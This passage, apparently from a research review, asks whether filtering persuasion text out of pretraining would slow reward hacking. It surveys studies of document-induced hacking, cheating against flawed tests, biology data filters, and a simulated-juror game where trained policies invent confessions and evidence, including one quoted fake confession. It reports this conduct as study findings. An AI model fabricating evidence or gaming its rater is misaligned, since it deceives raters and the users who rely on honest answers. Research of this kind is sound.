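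Hu and colleagues further trained pretrained models on the documents and then gave them tempting requests. One request asked for a highly persuasive phone review based on the phone's specifications, and the model counted as hacking if it exaggerated the features or played down known problems. Another asked for an impressive description of an artwork, which invited pretentious, empty language. Both tasks are much closer to persuading a human reader than rewriting a test file is. Before answering, the model wrote in a scratchpad that it had been told nobody would monitor, and the researchers also checked the scratchpad for reasoning about how to maximise reward.

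| Model and measure | No documents | "Always hacks" | "Never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model: reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku: reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest model: reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The documents could increase or reduce hacking, but most answers still contained none. In one smaller model, though, the "always hacks" documents did not increase hacking, and in another, which often strayed from the task anyway, the "never hacks" documents did not reduce it.

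The "never hacks" documents made the largest model reason about reward more often in its scratchpad but hack less. Some of those documents state that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. The documents seem to have changed both how often the model considered reward and which behaviour it expected to earn it.

### What later training left behind

Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku models through several versions of realistic post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless answers. This removed the most serious effects. Attempts to overwrite a Python test had been rare even after training on the "always hacks" documents (0.09% of answers), and they fell to zero or statistically close to it. Deceptive behaviour returned to normal in all but one version, where a rise from 0.1% to 1.5% remained.

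Subtler effects were more persistent. Models that had read the "always hacks" documents still hacked slightly more after every version of post-training, although some differences may be due to chance. The "never hacks" documents still reduced hacking after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised fine-tuning. The documents also still affected how often models agreed with a user's politics, except after fine-tuning on the data used for production models.

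Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning preserves more because it trains the model on its own answers, while supervised fine-tuning trains it on answers from elsewhere. If so, a persuasion filter's effect might also survive reinforcement learning better than it survives fine-tuning. An experiment that skipped the usual fine-tuning could then overstate how much of the effect would remain in a finished model.

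In a small additional experiment, the researchers started with models that rarely reasoned about reward after supervised fine-tuning. They then used reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted both proper solutions and hacks that met the literal request. Hacking increased in all the models, but those previously trained on the "always hacks" documents came to reason about reward much more often than the others. Earlier documents can therefore influence what a model learns from reward even after their visible effects have nearly disappeared. However, the clear difference was in the reasoning, and the experiment doesn't establish that the documents made hacking begin sooner or level off at a higher rate.

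Training on the documents also made the models less capable. They reached lower final scores in reinforcement learning and wrote fewer working Python functions than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. This could increase or decrease hacking, because a weaker model has more reason to look for a shortcut, as o4-mini did when it couldn't solve a puzzle, but may be worse at carrying it out. Comparing the models trained on each document set with each other reduces the problem, since both groups had extra training. But one set was about 60% larger, and nobody has shown that the two groups lost the same amount of ability.

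### Follow-ups with newer models

A more recent study, *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), measured how quickly a model exploits its reward after training on documents about reward hacking, which Hu and colleagues could not do. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 200 million tokens of documents that present reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses. They then ran reinforcement learning on programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and prompts that hinted at ways to cheat. The model trained on the documents was cheating in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps, while the model without that training learned to cheat more slowly and less reliably.

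In both groups, the runs that learned to cheat ended with a cheating rate of almost 100%, so the documents changed when cheating began but not how common it became. The task makes a high final rate hard to avoid, because honest solutions fail the incorrect tests and can't compete with cheating once the policy has found it. The averages also leave out runs that never learned to cheat, some of which might have done so with more than 24 training steps.

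Jose and Stastny attribute the faster learning to both the information about the exploits in the documents and the approval of their use. Both groups already got hints in the prompt, so the approval may have mattered more. They had no documents that described the same exploits with disapproval, which would have separated the two effects.

Models that learn to cheat can start to misbehave more broadly. Jose and Stastny had hoped the documents would prevent this by making models consider cheating acceptable, but they did not. When questioned, the trained models defended reward hacking, but after learning to cheat they scored worse for misalignment than models that had not been trained on the documents. Another set of documents, which linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their outcomes), changed the models' moral answers as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude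 that documents can create a new association more easily than they can override one from pretraining. If that holds for persuasion, training a policy on documents in which its raters see through flattery would be a poor substitute for filtering the original text.

Less specific descriptions may have little effect on exploitation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories about AI systems behaving either well or badly. After further training in reasoning, the two versions still differed on multiple-choice questions that resembled the stories. On tests in which the model acted as an agent, including programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set. The stories described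 how AI systems behave in general, while Jose and Stastny's documents covered the behaviour that reinforcement learning later rewarded.

The effect of a description also depends on how much reinforcement learning the model has had. The pattern that Højmark and colleagues found with broken promises also appeared with harmless coding styles. Late versions of o3 followed a grader's supposed preference more than early versions did, while their sensitivity to the preferences of users or OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little. A model that has learned to work for its grader seems to make more use of information about what the grader likes. However, Højmark and colleagues gave the models the documents after reinforcement learning, whereas a filter acts long before it.

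### Demonstrations and descriptions

A demonstration gives the model an action to copy, which directly makes it more likely to take that action. Descriptions mostly work by changing what the model expects to be normal or rewarded, and any change in behaviour has to follow from those expectations. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect outside reward hacking. The documents that models read before identical fine-tuning changed which values they learned from it.

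The studies can't show whether examples of cheating or descriptions of it have a stronger effect, because their results come from different stages of training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time after training on 190 examples of cheating, which contained at most about 0.4 million tokens, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating. In the largest Anthropic model, about 150 million tokens of description raised hacking only to 9.1%, but that was measured before any such reinforcement learning. At that stage, the models trained on cheating examples still cheated close to 0% of the time. A fair comparison would give copies of one policy the same number of tokens of each kind and then train them against the same rater.

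The difference matters for a filter that removes sales manuals but leaves the flattery in novels and chat logs, because Countdown-Code suggests that a few demonstrations may be enough. But its models were trained on each example five times, shortly before reinforcement learning and in the same format as the task. Flattery in a novel teaches a model much less about how to answer a user's question.

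### Adding text and removing it

Both studies added text to models that had already completed ordinary pretraining. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples they had added, the model behaved much as it had without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reduced hacking by adding an opposing claim in their "never hacks" documents. Neither study removed anything the models had learned in pretraining, so neither shows that filtering would have the opposite effect to adding.

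*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment that did both. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different versions of the same corpus, then counted how often each model chose the misaligned option in multiple-choice scenarios. They wrote the added documents around one set of questions and held out a second set.

| Change to the training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
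|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Removed discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI reduced misaligned choices by 18 percentage points on the held-out questions, while adding stories of misaligned AI made no difference there. Someone who had seen only the second result would have wrongly predicted that filtering would do nothing. The filter was the larger change, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining documents, while the added stories made up about 1% of the text. It also removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion of AI. After post-training, the model with the added stories made fewer misaligned choices than the unfiltered model, so the direction of an effect can change later in training. None of these models trained against a flawed rater.

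Timing is another reason to expect a difference. In the same experiments, adding documents near the end of base training changed the models' choices more than spreading them throughout, even though the late additions used about a tenth as much text. Khalifa et al. and Hu et al. both added their material late and in concentrated form. The persuasion text that a filter removes is scattered across pretraining, so removing it may have less effect than these studies suggest.

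A filter might also have to remove nearly every example. Llama-3.2-3B's cheating still levelled off at about 80% when the share of cheating examples was cut from 20% to 5%. If flattery works the same way, a filter that catches most examples would delay exploitation without reducing its final level. Removing every example kept Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating near zero, but those examples were easy to recognise and confined to one small dataset. Compliments appear throughout ordinary writing, and a model trained without any would probably be poor at conversation.

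## Removing a subject from pretraining data

Searches of arXiv turn up no pretraining filter aimed at persuasion or manipulation. A developer may have built one privately, since companies rarely publish exactly what their filters remove. However, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names some filtered categories, chiefly sexual content and personal data. The best evidence about removing a whole subject comes from biology, where researchers have pretrained otherwise identical models with and without that subject.

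### A filter for dangerous biology

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, and this usually undoes safeguards that developers added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist such tampering better if it had never read dangerous material. The paper used the advanced biology covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics related to biological weapons, as a fairly harmless stand-in for that material.

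The filter had two steps. A program first searched each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the target topics. About 92% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and were kept. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then scored the rest, and the filter removed those above a threshold. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. A cruder version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged.

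The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included more scientific papers and worked instructions. The filtered models trained on a little of their text more than once so that every model got the same amount of training.

| Filter | Documents removed, main phase | Documents removed, final phase | Target test, options shown | Target test, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
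|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, plus classifier in final phase | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either version of the target test. The filtered models scored at about that level when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their general ability hardly changed. The gain in the last row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering helps.

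O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the target material in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the post-training safeguards, but it didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

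The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when the prompt supplied it, and did well on questions about a biology paper when given its abstract. A persuasion filter would have the same gap. If a training prompt asks for a sales letter and includes a good example, the policy can learn some of what the filter removed, so experimenters would have to screen the prompts as well.

The resistance to fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning against a rater. Trying out answers on a rater can teach a policy that a compliment raises its score, but not which mutations help a virus spread.

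### Facts and dispositions

Filters for toxic or generally harmful text have worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues cite two teams, one of them Maini and colleagues, whose filtered models were sometimes easier to talk into harmful answers after safety training than unfiltered ones. They also tested two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one filtered and one unfiltered. Fine-tuning on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests corrupted the filtered model almost as much as the unfiltered one. When the prompt contained examples of compliance, the filtered model was considerably more likely to comply than the unfiltered one.

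O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the behaviour requires. A scientific fact is precise and appears in a small share of documents, so a model that has missed those documents can't state it. Toxicity and compliance are dispositions that need only a certain style of response, so a model can write an insult using words it learned from harmless text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that models represent dangerous knowledge and toxic language differently, though its experiments concern removal after training.

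The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a loose comparison, because the biology models and Maini's models differed in size, later training and testing methods. Filtering can also shift a disposition. In *Alignment Pretraining*, removing discussion of AI made models choose misaligned options less often. However, adding stories about well-behaved AI helped more, and filtering as well brought only marginal further gains. Dispositions may be easier to change by adding text than by removing it.

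Persuasion involves both facts and dispositions. One fact is that people judge a price against the first number they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. Opening an answer with a compliment is mostly a disposition. Other tactics rely on general skill. For example, a policy can invent a convincing reference only after learning what real ones look like, which it does from academic papers that no persuasion filter would remove.

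If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering pretraining data should help most against biases that a policy can exploit only with a specific technique, and help little against simpler ones, such as a bias toward compliments. Wang and colleagues planted simpler biases in CHERRL, so filtering might make little difference there even if it worked well against more demanding tactics.

### How filtering could backfire

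Both teams that filtered harmful text thought that a model may need to understand bad behaviour in order to avoid it. The same could apply to flattery. Suppose developers use a few hundred examples to train a model not to flatter. An unfiltered model can connect these examples with what it has read about flattery and avoid forms they didn't cover, whereas a filtered model might learn to avoid only the phrases it was shown. The filtered model would then flatter more at the start of reinforcement learning, which would give training more flattery to reinforce, and exploitation could begin sooner.

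Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found the opposite for medicine. They removed medical text from pretraining, then trained the models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. A model that had never seen the medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable rise in other refusals. A model whose filter had removed whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

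Rathi and Radford think refusing medical questions was easy because the model only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That distinction doesn't help with toxic language, because its words also appear in harmless text. Flattery is probably closer to toxicity, since "excellent", "insightful" and "as an expert" are common in all kinds of text.

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to work for a model's character too, but O'Brien and colleagues' account makes this doubtful. A small experiment could help settle the matter for persuasion before any reinforcement learning. Experimenters could train copies of the filtered and unfiltered models not to flatter, using the same examples, and count how often each flatters on new kinds of prompt. A higher count for the filtered model would show that the filter had backfired.

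### Three widths for a persuasion filter

The biology filter could rely on words such as "phlebovirus", which rarely appear outside the subject. O'Brien and colleagues kept a search term only if the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its uses in their labelled collection. Few persuasion terms would pass, because sales words such as "pitch", "lead" and "close" are common in other contexts. Even in biology, the keyword step caught 98% of the target documents in a mixed test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on target. The documents that the full filter removed included an article about oil prices during the pandemic and another about a cancelled basketball tournament.

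A persuasion filter also needs a boundary. The invented documents below show where three possible boundaries would fall.

| Document | Manuals only | Manuals and the psychology of bias | Those plus persuasive writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course on closing a sale | removed | removed | removed |
| Textbook chapter on anchoring | kept | removed | removed |
| Charity appeal | kept | kept | removed |
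| Newspaper opinion column | kept | kept | removed |
| Novel in which a courtier flatters a king | kept | kept | kept |
| Forum reply that begins "Great question" | kept | kept | kept |

A filter for manuals alone would remove sales courses, negotiation guides, propaganda handbooks and similar advice. A classifier could find most of them by topic. The model would lose some ability to help with honest selling, and perhaps to recognise fraud, because the classifier might also remove consumer warnings that explain the same tricks. Psychology textbooks that explain why the tricks work and advertisements that use them would stay in the data, so if the filter had no effect on exploitation, the model might have learned the same things from those.

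**Manuals and the psychology of bias.** The wider filter also removes research and popular writing on errors of judgment, including studies of framing, deference to authority and confirmation bias. It should cover papers on the errors of human graders and LLM judges, which are almost manuals for exploiting raters. The model would become less useful for behavioural economics, survey design and the study of diagnostic errors in medicine. It might also be worse at detecting when a user is reasoning badly. It would still be trained on examples of persuasion in speeches, advertisements and everyday talk.

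Widening a filter may make the removed subject only slightly harder to relearn. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on Wikipedia without its biology articles. A stricter filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Restoring biology knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took 85 million tokens of fine-tuning after the narrow filter and 92 million after the strict one, about 8% more. The strict filter also did more damage to knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

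The widest filter also removes persuasive writing, such as advertisements, speeches, opinion columns, sermons, legal briefs and cover letters. These texts share a purpose but not a vocabulary, so a model has to classify them by purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, warns that such classifiers can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. If a classifier treated unfamiliar political arguments as propaganda and familiar ones as information, the filter would change the trained model's politics as well as its knowledge of persuasion.

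A filter this wide would probably also make the model worse at arguing and explaining, and could shrink the corpus considerably. As Rathi and Radford removed more tokens, up to half of the corpus, performance fell in all areas. If the filtered policy then exploited its rater more slowly, the cause could be poor writing rather than ignorance of people. Even this filter would leave the courtier and the forum reply in the corpus.

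The middle filter width fits the hypothesis best, because the hypothesis is about text that explains how to influence people. Using the widest filter would instead test whether examples of persuasion matter too.

### Removing passages or parts of the model

If a novel contains a courtier's flattering speech, a document filter must keep or remove the whole novel, while a token filter could remove only the speech. Rathi and Radford found that this precision helped when they filtered out medical text. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The effect of both filters grew with model size, up to their largest model of 1.8 billion parameters.

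One version of the filter replaced medical tokens with a blank, and the other left them readable but did not train the model to predict them. The second would work badly for persuasion. If a courtier compliments a king, the model would still read the compliment and learn to predict the king's grateful reply, which would teach it that compliments work. Replacing the compliment with a blank avoids most of this.

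The harder problem is deciding which tokens to remove. Rathi and Radford's classifier was good at spotting medical tokens, scoring 0.894 where 1 means no errors, but adding even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. A classifier for flattery would have to label sentences such as "this is a wonderful essay", which may be manipulative in one conversation and sincere in another.

Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of labelling errors. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Labelled text on that subject can update only the reserved part, which the researchers delete after training. In a test with English and Spanish stories, they left 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The unlabelled Spanish had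 also mostly updated the reserved part.

This could help with persuasion, since any classifier would miss many examples. But insincere praise may look exactly like sincere praise, whereas Spanish differs from English in almost every word. The method also needed about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found a larger drawback in a related method, which made models worse even before anything was deleted. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies the idea to mixture-of-experts models, which are built from many separate blocks, by moving hazardous knowledge into blocks that developers can remove.

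Training the behaviour out of a finished model would take much less compute than any of these methods. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 GPU hours to pretrain, more than a hundred times as many as a CHERRL run. But removal after training tends to be easy to reverse. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a standard method of this kind was undone by 13 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), ten fine-tuning steps could restore most of the removed deception. A policy treated in this way might recover its flattery almost as soon as reward favoured it, in which case the result would be little evidence about the effect of pretraining data.

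### Checking the filter before reinforcement learning

Experimenters should check the filter's effect after pretraining and again just before reinforcement learning, because the training in between can undo it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning image generators on safe images alone made every model produce unsafe images more often. The fine-tuning data must also pass the persuasion filter, since about 190 bad examples were enough to change what a model learned in Countdown-Code.

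The easiest check is to read a sample of what the filter kept, but this can't show that the filter caught everything. If nobody finds a manual among 300 randomly chosen documents, up to about 1% of the corpus could still be manuals. In O'Brien and colleagues' main corpus of about 410 million documents, that would be about 4.1 million manuals.

A second check measures how well each model predicts new text. The filtered model should do clearly worse on unseen manuals, slightly worse on neighbouring subjects and about as well on everything else. A drop everywhere would mean that the filter had damaged the model generally. A placebo filter that removes the same amount of unrelated text would help to confirm this.

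Questions about persuasion test knowledge more directly, but models can often guess the answers. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest option scored 46%, and three models all answered nearly a third of the questions correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions from one version of the test. They also gave both kinds of model extra practice at multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about 2 points and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain it.

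Anthropic has published a set of arguments with ratings of how far each one changed readers' agreement with a claim. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) used these ratings to pair strong and weak arguments for the same claim, and used the pairs to train models to persuade. Experimenters could use the same pairs to test whether filtering removed knowledge of persuasion. If the filter worked, the filtered model should be worse than an unfiltered one at picking the argument that moved readers more.

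A relearning test shows whether the knowledge is missing or only suppressed. Experimenters fine-tune a copy of the filtered model on the removed text and count the tokens it needs to match the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that made each model recover fastest, because a poorly suited rate could make a model look resistant to relearning. *DETER* (2026), which suppresses a subject during pretraining instead of removing it, does the same.

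Slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rescaling some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model without changing its answers. In a short fine-tuning test, the rescaled model relearned more slowly than a filtered one, even though it had been trained on all the biology. Relearning speed therefore depends partly on how a model stores its weights, so experimenters should compare it with the results of the other checks.

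Looking for the subject in a model's internal activity is a less useful way to check whether filtering removed it. Rathi and Radford's filtered models had little medical knowledge, but a simple classifier reading their internal activity could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as in an unfiltered model. Internal activity can differ on unusual passages even when the model has little knowledge of their subject.

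The last check is of the policies' behaviour. Experimenters should ask each policy to flatter or to claim false authority a few hundred times, then sample several thousand ordinary answers and count how often it does so unprompted. They should also measure how often the rater accepts these attempts. Based on the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their maths runs, an unfiltered policy that claims false authority in 4% of answers, with the rater accepting 60% of the claims, would reach onset at about step 43. If the filtered policy's figures were 3.6% and 58%, onset would come at about step 50. Detecting a seven-step delay would take many repeated runs, even if the filtered model had failed every question about the psychology of influence.

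## Training a model to persuade a simulated juror

In the reinforcement-learning experiments so far, policies earned reward through some feature of the answer, such as a closing blessing or an edited test. None had to persuade a listener, which is where knowledge of persuasion should help most. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained models to change a listener's mind. The models became much more persuasive, but they also invented far more evidence.

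### The Old Bailey game

The policy plays the prosecutor in a trial. Another language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, plays a juror, whose opinion determines the reward. The cases come from transcripts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, from 1674 to 1913. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had already split these transcripts into items of evidence, such as a constable's account of finding a stolen bag. A language model labelled how strongly each item supported guilt, and crowdworkers largely agreed with the labels.

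Wei and colleagues used 1,121 cases for training and 100 for testing. The prosecutor sees the full list of evidence, while the juror sees only a short description of the case. The prosecutor argues in three turns, and after each one the juror replies and reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

where the format score only encourages the correct layout. A neutral juror starts at 0.5. A stubborn juror starts at 0.1, and its prompt tells it to demand overwhelming proof. A policy can therefore gain at most 0.5 from the neutral juror and 0.9 from the stubborn one, and it gains only by arguing for guilt, however weak the case.

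The fixed list makes it possible to count fabrications. In an open debate, it is hard to tell whether a model has invented a fact or remembered an obscure one. Here, an LLM auditor compares the arguments with the list and counts specific claims, such as a named witness or a document, that appear in neither the list nor the case description. Like a hidden reference score, this count relies on information that the juror lacks.

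The prosecutor's prompt includes an instruction to be honest. According to the juror's prompt, the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but whatever it reveals is "always true". Wei and colleagues don't call this a planted bias, but it works like one, because a policy that invents evidence can exploit the juror's documented weakness.

### From one invented claim to six

Wei and colleagues trained their main policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 100 steps. Against the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. After training, the juror's final belief therefore averaged about 0.96.

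Over the same 100 steps, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. The 4B model ended up fabricating in 73% of games when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all games when trained against the stubborn one.

Bayes' rule, which the juror's prompt tells it to follow, suggests why the stubborn juror drew out more fabrication:

odds of guilt after = odds of guilt before × likelihood ratio

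The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the defendant is guilty than if he is innocent. A juror who starts at 0.5 needs evidence with a combined ratio of 24 to reach a belief of 0.96, and a juror who starts at 0.1 needs a ratio of 216. The real evidence in a case may not be that strong, but a policy can invent evidence of any strength.

In one published game, two men are accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. After the first argument, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness to the theft and no confession. In its next turn, the trained 4B model produced a confession, supposedly a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a public house, although every trial in the collection predates 1914. If a juror considers such a note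 50 times more likely from a guilty man than from an innocent one, the note alone raises its belief from 0.45 to about 0.98. The juror had just listed the missing evidence, so the model could supply it without understanding the juror's psychology.

The untrained models already invented about one claim per game, and the juror had instructions to believe such claims, so the models' propensity to fabricate and the juror's acceptance were probably both high before training began. That may be why fabrication spread so much sooner than self-praise did in CHERRL, although the rewards and training settings also differed.

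The counts depend on the auditor. Wei and colleagues had doctoral students review its verdicts on 30 games, and the students agreed with the auditor 95% of the time (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). However, these games came from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misconduct, not from the models that fabricated most. One published example of a fabricated claim, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of a killing, also looks like a statement about missing evidence, which the auditor was instructed not to count. A sixfold rise is probably too large to be an auditing error, but the exact numbers are less certain. Wei and colleagues also seem to have trained each version only once.

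### Other subjects and other listeners

The policies also fabricated more in two settings on which they had never trained. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced both to study deception. In the first, a seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, and the true state of features such as the garage is known. In the second, a nutritionist advises a patient using five statements, some of them false. Wei and colleagues tested 211 versions of the first and 28 of the second. After 100 steps of training on trials alone, both models made up substantially more claims, and the 8B model's count more than doubled.

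The habit therefore spread to new subjects. It is less clear whether it would also appear with a more suspicious listener, since Abdulhai and colleagues designed their settings around a naive listener who assumes that stated facts are very probably true.

Persuasive skill can carry over between listener models. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* reports that small policies trained against one Llama listener also became more persuasive to Mistral and Qwen listeners.

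Training on other simulated audiences has also made models more deceptive. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models had explicit instructions to remain truthful, but a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation.

### Forty-two ways to persuade

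Fabrication was one of several strategies that became more common. To track them, Wei and colleagues extended an earlier taxonomy to 42 persuasion strategies and classed 31 as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. Four of the misaligned ones distort the facts, and the other seven coerce the listener. Training on belief shift alone raised the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than 25%.

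They then used 8,800 games to examine which strategies were associated with larger shifts in the stubborn juror's belief. A case with strong evidence may end in conviction whatever the prosecutor does, so a simple comparison would be misleading. They therefore removed the average effects of the case, the model and the prompt from both the juror's final belief and the record of whether each strategy appeared, and then correlated what remained.

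Both honest and dishonest strategies were associated with larger shifts, and the table lists five of them. The last column is inferred from the definitions, since nobody has tested a filter on any of these strategies.

| Strategy | What the prosecutor does | Class | Likely effect of a persuasion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False information | Invents evidence | Misaligned | Small |
| Misrepresentation | Distorts a real item of evidence | Misaligned | Small |
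| Belief coercion | Dictates the probability or verdict | Misaligned | Small |
| Logical appeal | Reasons towards a conclusion | Aligned | Small |
| Anchoring | Uses the first information given as a reference point | Aligned | Could make it rarer or clumsier |

The taxonomy sorts tactics by whether they are acceptable, not by whether they depend on persuasion knowledge. The strategies it calls aligned include time pressure, artificial scarcity, priming and appeals to confirmation bias, all common subjects in books on influence. A persuasion filter could therefore weaken many tactics that the taxonomy allows without reducing the use of invented evidence.

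Belief coercion may also work partly because the juror is a language model that has to output a number. In the theft case, the policy wrote that the evidence pushed the probability of guilt to over 90%, which gave the juror a figure to copy. This is closer to the messages posing as instructions to the grader in the maths experiment than to ordinary persuasion.

These correlations can't show that a strategy caused the shift, because several strategies often appear in the same argument and the juror's replies can influence which ones the policy tries next. Experimenters could test the effect of fabrication directly by adding one invented item to an otherwise unchanged argument and measuring the difference in the juror's belief.

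### Did the models know they were inventing evidence?

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a policy presents a claim that it can recognise as false, and hallucination when it mistakes its own invention for part of the record. To tell the two apart, they collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asked all three versions of the model whether each claim was true.

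They asked in two ways. In one, the model saw the case, the evidence and the claim, with no mention of its role as prosecutor. In the other, it saw the conversation up to and including its claim, and then a judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions of the models were worse at recognising them. Both models also made more mistakes when questioned in the role of prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was hallucination.

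However, every claim in the test was false, so a model that had only become more likely to answer "true" would also appear to have become worse at recognising fabrication. Including real evidence would distinguish between the two explanations.

If some of the inventions really were mistakes, reward could reinforce fabrication without the model planning to deceive, as with the accidental early exploits in the programming experiments.

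### Which remedies lasted

Wei and colleagues first tried adding definitions of all 42 strategies to the policy's prompt and forbidding the 11 misaligned ones. In some versions, they also fine-tuned the policy on 614 clean games before reinforcement learning. The games came from either the policy's own base model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. In another approach, they subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy that the auditor found.

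| Remedy | When measured | Fewer misaligned strategies per game, 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Before RL | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and own demonstrations | Before RL | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | Before RL | 45.1% | 16.4% |
| Guidance and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% | 60.5% |

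Once training rewarded only the shift in belief, without the penalty, the policies quickly returned to misaligned strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better behaved. In one game, a policy listed the forbidden strategies in its reasoning and wrote that it would avoid them, but then cited an invented letter from a secretary.

The penalty worked better, but it made the policies less persuasive than training on belief shift alone. With guidance and the penalty, belief shift improved by 27.3% for the 4B model and 26.0% for the 8B model. Adding the GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations raised these gains to 31.0% and 48.5% and gave the best balance between persuasion and good conduct.

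Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones, which may be partly because the penalty applies once for each type of strategy, so six invented claims are penalized no more than one. Suppose a false confession raises the juror's belief from 0.45 to 0.98. The policy gains 0.53 and loses 0.30, so the lie still increases its net reward, and further lies in the same game add no penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would test this explanation.

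The same auditor set the penalty and measured the improvement, so a policy could have learned to fool it. The human check reduces this concern because it included games from penalty-trained models.

Wei and colleagues also trained the policies to recognise fabrication while still rewarding them for belief shift. The policies became almost perfect at recognising it, but they used misaligned strategies about as often as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the policies much better at recognising fabrication. A policy's ability to recognise false claims is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will make them, at least when false claims earn reward.

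### Why a persuasion filter might miss fabrication

Inventing a confession requires knowing what confessions look like and that they are strong evidence. A policy can learn both things from court reports and detective novels. A filter that removes persuasion manuals and texts on the psychology of bias would leave most of these in the corpus, so it might have little effect on fabrication. This is an inference, because every model that Wei and colleagues trained had ordinary pretraining without such a filter.

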